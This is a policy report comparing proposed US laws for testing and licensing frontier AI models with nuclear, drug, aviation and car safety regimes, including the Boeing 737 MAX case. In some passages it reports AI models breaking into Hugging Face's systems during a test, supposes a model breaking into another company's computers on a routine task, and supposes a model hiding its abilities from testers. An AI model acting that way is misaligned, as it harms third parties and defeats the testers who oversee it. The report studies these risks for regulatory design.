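The comparison with the AEC has limits. The center doesn't license models, so it can't approve a dangerous one to help the industry. In June 2026 Commerce also forced the shutdown of Anthropic's best models, which a soft regulator would be unlikely to do. The AEC wasn't always soft either, and Walker credits its staff with careful assumptions and demanding standards, which they often imposed over the industry's protests.

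But the AEC also promoted nuclear power, which made even its good work hard to believe. By 1971 it had hidden troubling test results, and critics could plausibly claim that it cared more about building reactors than about safety. The same loss of trust would be a serious danger for the AI center, which has little to offer besides credible findings. If it reports favorably on a model, customers and foreign governments will want to know whether the Commerce Department's sales goals influenced the result.

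Some bills in Congress would move the center. Congressional staff who studied a separate nuclear regulator in the 1950s advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. That worry is reasonable for AI too, since access to other government scientists helps the center attract talent. A separate agency would also still be subject to political pressure. Trump removed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and Hanson said the president had given no cause. Commerce could keep the center for now if the law gave the center's director a fixed term and the right to publish findings without the secretary's approval. The case for separation would be much stronger once the center could block a release.

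### Does it take a disaster?

Drug regulation advanced mainly after people died or were seriously harmed. Congress first required licences for vaccines and similar products in 1902, after contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed 13 children in St. Louis. The 1938 law followed deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide, and the 1962 law followed birth defects caused by thalidomide. The Three Mile Island accident led the NRC to pay much more attention to operator training, emergency planning and how small equipment failures can combine into a severe accident.

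The NRC is an exception, because no American reactor had caused a public disaster when it was created in 1974. But years of controversy had damaged the AEC's reputation, and the energy crisis gave the industry's supporters their own reason to want a new agency. An AI authority could win support in a similar way if developers came to prefer one predictable regulator to sudden letters from the Commerce Department.

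Waiting for a disaster would also be much riskier with AI. Nobody could recover every copy of a dangerous open-weight model the way inspectors could recover bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide. Carpenter and Ezell, who generally favor starting with lighter rules and learning from them, acknowledge that the most severe AI harms could create a situation that is hard to escape.

Congress also tends to pass whatever bill is ready after a disaster. In 1938 and 1962 it was already debating drug bills, and the deaths and birth defects broke the deadlock. The 1962 law's most expensive requirement, proof of effectiveness, had little to do with thalidomide, which the existing safety law had kept off the market. *Certified Safe* recommends building the foundations for AI approval before imposing it on frontier models. Congress could first settle deadlines, appeals and the rules for internal testing, while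 it has time to debate them.

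## What do aviation and car safety show about makers testing their own products?

American aircraft and car makers do most of the safety testing on their own products, and flying and driving have both become much safer. But this works only if the government finds out about serious problems in time. Boeing was rushing to sell its 737 MAX against a rival Airbus plane and played down new software on it, and 346 people died in two crashes. AI developers who tested their own models for the government would have similar reasons to play down a problem.

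### How an airliner gets its certificate

An aircraft maker can't sell a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design by issuing a type certificate. In the process described in the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the maker applies and the FAA sets the "certification basis", the list of rules the design must meet. The FAA can add special conditions for features the ordinary rules don't cover. The maker then writes a plan for proving that the design meets each rule by tests, analysis, inspections or simulation, and the FAA decides whether those methods are sound.

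The maker builds prototypes, and the FAA inspects them. The maker then runs ground and flight tests under FAA oversight and corrects any faults. If the design meets every rule, the FAA issues the type certificate. A separate production certificate allows mass production once the FAA is satisfied with the maker's quality controls.

According to the FAA, certifying a new type of aircraft takes five to nine years, and certifying a changed version of an existing one usually takes three to five. AI developers couldn't wait that long, but an AI law could copy the order of the steps, with the regulator and the company agreeing on the tests and the pass mark before testing begins. Neither could then change the pass mark after seeing the score.

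### Boeing employees who work for the FAA

The FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists, but they can't check every part of every plane. So federal law lets the agency delegate checks to qualified people at the manufacturer. Boeing pays its delegates, but they act for the FAA when they decide whether a design meets the FAA's rules.

The FAA was meant to delegate only well-understood or low-risk work and handle anything new or critical to safety itself, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In many projects, delegates do more than 90% of the certification work.

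The FAA says it has used delegation since the 1920s and has never let companies certify themselves. The practical case for delegation is strong, because Boeing's engineers know a new Boeing plane better than any official could. An AI developer's staff have the same advantage. But their employer decides their pay and promotions, and it loses money if they delay a launch.

### The race that produced the 737 MAX

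In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, which had new engines and promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees he didn't expect Boeing to put new engines on its 737. He preferred to design a new plane. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing changed its mind within months. An industry analyst put the cost of new engines for the 737 at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new plane.

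Boeing had to mount the larger engines farther forward and higher on the wings, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. If the nose rises too far, a plane can stall and lose altitude. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on just one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could force a normally flying plane into a dive.

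Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed that training. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's delegates at Boeing agreed.

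### What the FAA didn't know

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four of the FAA's delegates knew about the test, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Boeing had no legal duty to share the result. In 2016 a delegate raised concerns within Boeing about faulty sensor data and MCAS switching on repeatedly, but did not tell the FAA.

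In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the plane's tail at low speeds. Hours later, FAA officials who didn't know about the redesign agreed to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Some FAA test pilots did learn of the redesign, but the engineer who reviewed the safety assessment said he was unaware of it when he recommended letting Boeing oversee the system, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. A regulator can therefore miss a danger even when some of its staff have the information. The US government's AI reviews could have the same problem, since the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's testing center each handle part of the work.

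Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA had planned to review MCAS itself but handed the final approval to Boeing late in the process. Boeing was responsible for 28 of the plane's 87 certification tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the plane.

### Two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA's certification engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after the crash.

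The FAA ordered new instructions for pilots but let the plane keep flying. In December the agency estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. Boeing was working towards an April deadline for new software when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another sensor failure, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. It stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

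### How much was the race to blame?

The House investigation's report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, puts heavy blame on commercial pressure. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room and cut 2,000 hours of work from one set of electronics tests. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded reported feeling "undue pressure". Boeing's January 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors is stronger evidence of deception, because the company admitted in it that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS.

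But Airbus was in the same race, and its A320neo had no comparable crashes. An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, also blamed the FAA, which had too few experienced specialists on the project. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), says extensive delegation isn't unsafe in itself if the regulator stays closely involved. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so the rules had serious gaps.

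The race with Airbus gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS, and weak oversight made that easy. An AI developer that found a dangerous ability a week before launch could be tempted to play it down too. Boeing's shortcut was also a bad business decision, because by January 2020 the crashes had cost the company nearly $19 billion, far more than the estimated cost of designing a new plane.

### The 2020 reform

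In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires makers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move a plane's controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must also approve the delegates, and it can't delegate findings on critical new features until it has checked the maker's assumptions about how pilots will react. Managers who interfere with delegates can face penalties. In 2022, the FAA added a policy that lets delegates speak freely to its officials at any time.

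These changes address the information that went missing, but they did not fix everything. An expert panel required by the act made 53 further recommendations in 2024. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General lists two of its own 14 recommendations as still open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to old designs. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

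A government can at least take back work it has delegated. In 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the job of certifying each new 737 MAX as ready to fly, and it didn't start sharing that job with Boeing again until September 2025. An AI law could likewise let the government take back testing from a company that hid a bad result.

### Investigators with no planes to sell or approve

Flying remains very safe. Deaths per passenger on US commercial flights fell by 95% in the two decades before 2018, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. By late 2019, only one passenger had died in an accident on a US airline in more than 10 years. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, but the airliner's certification was not the problem. Certification contributed to the long improvement, as did better engines, training and collision warnings, but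 their effects are hard to separate.

Much of that improvement came from learning from accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency since 1975, investigates them and publishes the probable causes. It can demand evidence but can't write rules or impose fines. It sends recommendations to the FAA, which must respond within 90 days but can refuse to follow them. Because the NTSB doesn't certify planes, it can criticize the FAA without defending certification decisions of its own.

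In 2014 the NTSB reported on battery fires that had grounded another Boeing plane, the 787. It found poor FAA oversight, flawed assumptions by Boeing, and serious faults that both the FAA and its delegates had missed. The FAA certified the 737 MAX more than two years later, after many of the same mistakes. The NTSB's warning was right, but the agency had no power to enforce it.

AI has no such board. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in depended on OpenAI's consent and did not cover whether the company's safeguards had worked. A board with a legal right to logs and interviews could have examined that question. Such a board would not delay releases, so it is one of the easier parts of aviation safety to copy.

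### Cars: sell first, check later

Car safety law gives makers more freedom. After Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* drew attention to dangerous designs, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966. The government writes safety standards, and makers certify that their own cars meet them. Makers don't need permission to sell a new model, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some cars from dealers and tests them.

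NHTSA also publishes crash-test ratings, which give carmakers a reason to do better than the minimum. An AI office could likewise test a released model through an ordinary customer account, but it would need the developer's help to test a version without safeguards.

In 2015 NHTSA estimated that car safety technologies had saved about 613,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, with seat belts responsible for more than half. Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 5.5 in 1966 to between 1 and 1.5 in recent years. Regulation was not the only cause, since roads and emergency medicine also improved, and makers introduced some features before the law required them. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars took more risks. Later research generally found that this added risk-taking cancelled only part of the benefit.

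Safety standards can take decades to come into force. The government first proposed an airbag rule in 1969, but after lawsuits and several changes of policy, front airbags were not required in all new cars until the 1998 model year. In 2008 Congress gave NHTSA three years to write a rule on what drivers can see behind them, but backup cameras were not required in all new cars until 2018. At that speed, an AI standard would be obsolete long before it took effect, so Congress would have to let the testing authority update its tests without writing a new regulation each time.

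Faster tests can also mislead. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, introduced a difficult crash test of a car's front corner on the driver's side. Makers strengthened their cars, but when the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs in 2016, only one earned the top rating, though all seven had done well on the driver's side. Volkswagen went further and used software that recognized official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. That is another reason to check AI models in ordinary use as well as in official tests.

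When a car has a dangerous defect, NHTSA can order a recall, and the maker must normally fix it for free. Recalls work poorly if the maker keeps quiet about the defect. Some General Motors employees knew about faulty ignition switches for about a decade before the company began recalling the cars in 2014. The company's compensation fund linked the defect to 124 deaths.

### Should AI developers hire private auditors?

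Private auditors are a middle option between government inspectors and a company's own staff. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's policy chief, launched a nonprofit called AVERI to promote independent audits of AI companies (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues 2026), the fullest proposal for such audits, proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how its managers make safety decisions.

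Auditors would see model internals, training records and other confidential material, and would interview staff. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Today's audits might therefore miss a deliberate effort like Boeing's to play down MCAS.

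Private auditors have advantages over both officials and company delegates. They can pay more than the government and hire faster. An auditor who works with several developers can also compare them and spread good methods. Customers and insurers could rely on one expert report instead of each judging a model themselves.

The main objection is that companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, about half of it for services other than auditing. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs with companies they have audited.

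An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make a large difference. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Central assignment may matter even more in AI, because an auditor with only five or six possible clients would depend heavily on keeping each one.

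Who reads the report also matters. Brundage and colleagues would give the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and give the public a summary. Under the White House accord of September 2026, auditors report to the board. The 737 MAX case is a strong argument for sending serious findings to the government as well, because the delegates' warnings did little good while they stayed inside Boeing.

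An audit that finds problems doesn't stop a release by itself. Customers or insurers might demand a clean audit, but a company could ignore them if it expected to earn more by launching. Licensing would let the government remove careless auditors, though it could also shut out small firms and make weak audits look official. Some bills before Congress would give auditors a formal role. Licensed auditors could provide staff that a testing authority badly needs, but they would be a poor substitute for the authority itself unless someone had the power to act on their findings.

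### One model, three regimes

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 April. On 15 March a tester finds a way to word requests so that the model writes working code for attacking banking software.

| Step | Approval | Delegated testing | Self-certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests, before 1 March | The government decides | The company proposes tests and the government agrees to them | The government publishes a standard and the company decides how to meet it |
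| Testing, 1–31 March | Government staff run or repeat the key tests | Approved employees or licensed auditors run them | The company's staff run them |
| The discovery, 15 March | The government decides whether a fix is good enough | The delegate decides, unless the government has kept that decision | The company decides |
| Release, 1 April | The model waits until the government agrees | The model can go out once the delegate has signed and the government has settled anything it kept | The company signs a declaration and releases the model |
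| A problem after release | The government can suspend its approval | The government can suspend the certificate and take back the testing | The government can order a fix or a recall |

Under an approval regime, the government could notice a weak fix by the company before anyone outside the company uses the model. With delegated testing, that chance depends on whether the delegate has to report the discovery. Under self-certification, government testers might find the weakness in mid-April, after criminals have had two weeks to use it.

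A law could combine all three. Companies could certify minor updates themselves, delegates could run established tests and report every serious failure, and the government could decide on new dangerous abilities. This is close to how the FAA meant to divide its work. But the FAA misjudged MCAS even with decades of experience to help it judge which parts of a plane were routine. An AI authority would have much less experience, so it should keep more decisions at first and delegate them as its tests prove reliable.

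## What would the bills before Congress create?

Three bills from late 2026 would put a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before it released a model. Under the SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, government staff would test models inside the companies before the companies used them, even internally. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the mildest of the three, would have private organizations do the checks and would set no binding federal safety standard. None had become law by 6 December 2026, and any that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January will have to be reintroduced.

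### How the three designs differ

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares who would test models under each bill and who could stop a release. It doesn't cover late reviews, appeals or budgets, so for those the table shows what each design implies or what ordinary federal law provides unless a bill changes it. Entries marked "July" come from the version of FRONTIER that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced that month, before Trahan revised it in November.

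| | FRONTIER (revised) | SAFE AI (draft) | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new office in Commerce, under an Under Secretary for AI Security (July) | The existing testing center in Commerce, with new powers | A new regulator in Commerce |
| Who is covered | Developers in tiers, by revenue and AI spending (July) | Developers of frontier models | Developers of advanced models |
| Who tests | Private verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private verification organizations |
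| When | Ongoing assessments of the largest developers (July) | Before internal use and before release | Before release |
| Standard | The company's own safety plan, with no binding federal standard | Safety standards set by the government | The regulator's conditions for approval |
| Is approval needed? | No, but the government can block a model | The model must meet the standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Yes |
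| If a review is late | The company can release the model unless the government blocks it | Depends on whether release has to wait for the tests | The model waits |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day (July) | Civil penalties, and liability for some harm to outsiders | A model without approval stays off the market |
| Appeals | Ordinary court review | Ordinary court review, with "due process" promised by the sponsors | Ordinary court review |
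| Funding | Yearly appropriations | Yearly appropriations | Yearly appropriations |
| State laws | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive |

Ordinary court review lets a company challenge an agency's final decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge can overturn the decision if the agency ignored important evidence or exceeded its powers. Anthropic mostly lacked this option in June 2026. Court challenges often take more than a year, and by then the blocked model would be out of date, so a power to block models needs a much faster appeal.

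Congress also normally creates a program in one law and funds it through separate annual laws. A new regulator could therefore have strong legal powers but a budget close to the center's current $10 million.

### FRONTIER: private checks on a company's own plan

The July version of FRONTIER, H.R. 9925, came from a much larger draft that Trahan and Obernolte published in June. They spent seven weeks taking comments and reworking the parts concerning the Commerce Department, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July.

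The bill sorts developers into tiers by size. Coverage depends on how much a company invests in AI research and development, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The top tier, "very large frontier developers", covers companies with higher revenue and spending. Each tier must follow its own rules and those for the tiers below it.

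If a rule covers only large companies, a regulator can check a company's size from its accounts before anyone has tested a model, and small companies avoid the paperwork. But a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A small company could retrain a powerful open-weight model to help with cyberattacks for a tiny fraction of the original model's cost.

Covered developers would publish a safety framework, a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. Licensed private organizations would make ongoing assessments of whether the very large developers' plans were good enough, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. Without a binding federal standard, one verifier might accept a plan that another would reject, and companies would have a reason to prefer the more lenient one.

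The July bill partly addresses this by having the GAO, Congress's audit office, report every year on the market for verifiers and on how independent they are of the AI industry. Developers may have to hire outside auditors before Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to do so by 31 December.

Developers would also have 72 hours to report a serious incident, down from 15 days in the June draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If the 72 hours started only when the developer discovered the incident, the report could still come much later than that. OpenAI took at least a week to find out that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, so it could have followed the rule and still reported the break-in well over a week after it happened.

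In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development as well as its release. The July bill allows this only for "imminent catastrophic risk". That standard fits a model that is already attacking power stations better than one that would make it easier for an amateur to produce a pathogen over the next year, because the company could argue that the pathogen risk was not imminent.

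The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day, which the US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opted in could enforce. A single violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, or about 0.04% of the $965 billion at which investors recently valued Anthropic. A company of that size might still pay the fines for several violations at once to avoid delaying an important product, so the power to stop a model is a much stronger threat.

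The July bill would have overridden state laws that imposed new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo audits or report incidents, which was one of its main attractions for the industry. The November revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

### SAFE: government testers inside the companies

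The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, since Maloy is a Republican from Utah. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and a full discussion draft about two weeks later. Beyer said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the sponsors were still asking experts for comments, so the details may change.

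SAFE has the widest reach because its tests come before a company uses a model internally. Under the other two bills, a company's engineers could work with a powerful new model for months before the main checks on its release. But even SAFE might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the main model involved was a research prototype and OpenAI was still measuring what it could do. To catch something like that, government evaluators would have to watch the developer's own tests instead of waiting until the company thought a model was ready for its staff.

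Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs describes the bill's emergency power more narrowly, as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

The most unusual part of the draft would let the center make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the "inputs" to development. The obvious input is computing power. A company might, for example, have to promise that its next model would use no more than three times the computing power of its last one.

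The center could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors with no people involved. AI speeding up its own development is called recursive self-improvement.

A limit on computing power would be fairly easy to check, but a company that found a more efficient training method could stay within it and still produce a far more capable model. A limit on capabilities would cover that model, if anyone could measure capabilities well enough. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement exists. Until one does, the center would probably have to rely on cruder signs, such as how much of a company's research code people still review.

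The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face was such a third party, since it had no part in OpenAI's test. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent accidents that no inspector has thought of, although it can't do much about a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. If it became law on 1 March 2027, most of its rules would start in September 2028. A company that releases a major model every three months would have released six by then. The emergency power would begin almost immediately, so the government could act against an obvious danger in the meantime.

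Some delay is reasonable, because the center would have to write standards and hire evaluators who could work inside several companies at once. But it doesn't need 18 months for everything. It already tests models for hacking and for biological and chemical risks, so Congress could make those tests compulsory first and allow more time for tests of loss of control and self-improvement, where the methods are much weaker.

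### MONITOR: no release without approval

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of a package of AI safety measures, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Of the three bills, only MONITOR would set up a full licensing system. Private organizations would verify the models, as under FRONTIER, but a company could not release a model until the regulator approved it, so an inconclusive test would keep it off the market.

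Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, which companies encountered with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. A licensing law would at least let companies read the process in advance and challenge the decision.

MONITOR's approvals would be only as reliable as the reports behind them. If companies chose and paid their own verifiers, the regulator might get reports that made each model look better than it was, much as the Federal Aviation Administration did with the 737 MAX. The regulator would need the power and staff to repeat some of the tests. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, argues that with only about five frontier developers, it might be faster for the government to run the assessments than to build a new private industry, and that the results would be more independent. This is a good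 argument for SAFE's approach, provided that Congress pays for the staff.

In September, Schiff (2026) also said in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that "truly independent monitors" inside the companies were one of the most promising ideas and that the law should require them at every company.

### Earlier designs

FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members released on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also covered subjects such as workforce training and AI literacy, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. It would have provided $100 million for the center, ten times its current regular annual appropriation, and suspended state laws on AI development for three years.

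Its safety rules would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. They would have had to publish a safety report before releasing a new frontier model and let auditors licensed by the center examine them. A company that broke the rules could have faced fines and court orders, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The center would mainly have supervised the auditors, and it would have had much less direct control over releases than the bills of late 2026 would give the government.

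The AI Security and Innovation Act is more modest. It would write the center into law, so that a future Commerce Secretary could not simply close it. It would cap the center's funding at $20 million, twice its present appropriation but far less than Britain spends on its AI Security Institute. It would also require a study of whether to move the center. The bill would be a sensible first step if Congress could agree on nothing else, because a permanent office keeps its experts and test methods. But companies could still refuse to be tested.

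None of the three main bills would take AI oversight out of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would put a testing program in the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories design nuclear weapons and have supercomputers and secure facilities. Testing would be mandatory for models above a threshold of computing power, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

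It is less clear whether a model would have to pass the Energy Department's tests or only undergo them. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that a developer could not sell a model until the model met the bill's safety criteria. But the stated purpose of the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later regulation, which sounds more like a research program than a licensing office.

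The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing or a new agency. Even nationalization would be an option for dealing with superintelligence, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* by MIRI, a research group that wants governments to stop superintelligence from being developed. Gathering evidence before designing a regulator makes sense, but the plan has become outdated. In the 14 months after the senators announced it, officials forced one model offline and delayed another without any such law.

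In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also give AI companies a "duty of care", generally a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people. Unlike the three main bills, it would override state AI laws.

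Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Her committee oversees the Commerce Department and would probably handle any Senate bill that gave the center new powers, though the framework itself isn't a bill. The day Cantwell published it, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers.

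The House's AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day as FRONTIER, is aimed at emergencies, but its reporting rule leaves out some accidents during testing.

### When a late review lets the model out

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law that would require the center to evaluate frontier models before release. The center would have no power to block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. In a commentary on the proposal, Khan concludes that the requirement would bind companies only as far as the center had the capacity to keep up with them.

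If the center had two teams and 30 days for each review, it could keep up on average with five companies that each release four models a year. But if all five submitted a model in the same week, the teams could review only two within the 30 days, and the other three would be released untested.

A company with a worrying model would also have a reason to submit it when the center was busiest. An administration that disliked the law could weaken it by leaving jobs unfilled, without needing Congress to amend it.

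Under OpenAI's proposal, a review could not stop a release even if it finished on time and found something alarming. The 1938 drug law also let a product go on sale if officials missed the deadline, but they could refuse permission before then. OpenAI did support holding companies liable for severe harms, which would give them some reason to respond to a bad result. Khan notes that the proposal treats liability as a single principle and leaves Congress the hard work of writing a usable rule. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stronger system, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

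All three main bills include a blocking power, so they avoid the most obvious weakness in OpenAI's plan, but staffing would still matter. Under FRONTIER, understaffed officials might not notice a danger in time to issue an order. Under MONITOR, a staff shortage would keep safe models off the market unless the bill treated a missed deadline as approval. A reasonable compromise would be to let a company whose review is late release its model only to a limited group of known customers until the review is finished.

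OpenAI wanted Congress to replace state laws on frontier AI. California's is already in force, and New York and Illinois have similar measures. If Congress set these laws aside before the federal regulator was ready, there could be a period with no working rules. The three main bills avoid this by leaving stronger state laws in place, which is particularly important for SAFE because of its 18-month wait.

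Vague definitions could cause further delay. Khan points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report. An AI law that told the regulator to prevent "severe risk" without defining it could face the same delay. The Great American AI Act tried to avoid this by defining terms such as catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and acceptable levels of risk mitigation, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

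### A borderline model under each bill

This example assumes that each bill has been in force long enough to work as intended. A very large developer finishes training a model on 1 March. It plans to let its engineers start using the model on 15 March and to release it to the public on 1 May. In tests using a harmless stand-in for making a pathogen, people with no training in biology get further with the model's help than without it. Some experts find the result worrying, while others think a good textbook would have helped almost as much.

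Under SAFE, government evaluators would test the model before 15 March, so the company's engineers might have to wait. If the government's standard set a clear limit on this kind of help and the model exceeded it, the company would have to add safeguards or retrain the model. If the standard was vague, the Commerce Secretary would have to decide whether the danger was unacceptable.

Under MONITOR, the engineers could probably start on 15 March, because the approval concerns release. A private organization would send its findings to the regulator, and the experts' disagreement would count against the company. The regulator could ask for a larger study with more volunteers. If that took until June, the public would get the model at least a month late, even if the study found nothing wrong.

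Under FRONTIER, the engineers could start on 15 March and the public would probably get the model on 1 May. The verifier would check whether the company's safety plan adequately addressed the risk, and a company that had promised to monitor users for suspicious biology questions might well pass. The Commerce Secretary could still step in, but would find it hard to call the danger imminent when the experts disagreed about whether it existed.

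The three bills would lead to much more similar outcomes if the test result were clear. If the model reliably guided beginners through every stage of the task, officials would have strong grounds to keep it from the public under any of the bills. If the model had hidden its ability from the testers, all three would probably allow its release on 1 May.

Now suppose that on 20 March the company's engineers give the model a routine task, and it breaks into another company's computers. Under SAFE, the developer could owe the other company damages. Under FRONTIER, the developer would have to report the break-in within 72 hours if the revised bill keeps the July rule, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend further development if the danger was great enough. MONITOR's approval requirement would not yet apply, but if the regulator learned of the break-in, it would have a strong reason to refuse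 permission for the May release.

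## Who supports a testing authority, who opposes it, and could it pass?

Many Democrats in Congress, a few Republicans and the AI developer Anthropic want compulsory testing of frontier models. President Trump, most Republican leaders and the investors behind the largest AI political fund have resisted it. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but they will still need four or five Republican senators to pass most bills and 11 or 12 to override a veto. A modest testing law could pass in 2027 or 2028 if Trump accepted it. A law requiring approval before release is much less likely to pass while he is president.

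### How the White House came to the June order

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The administration's AI Action Plan that July focused on removing rules that slowed AI down, but it also assigned the government's testing center to check frontier models for national-security risks.

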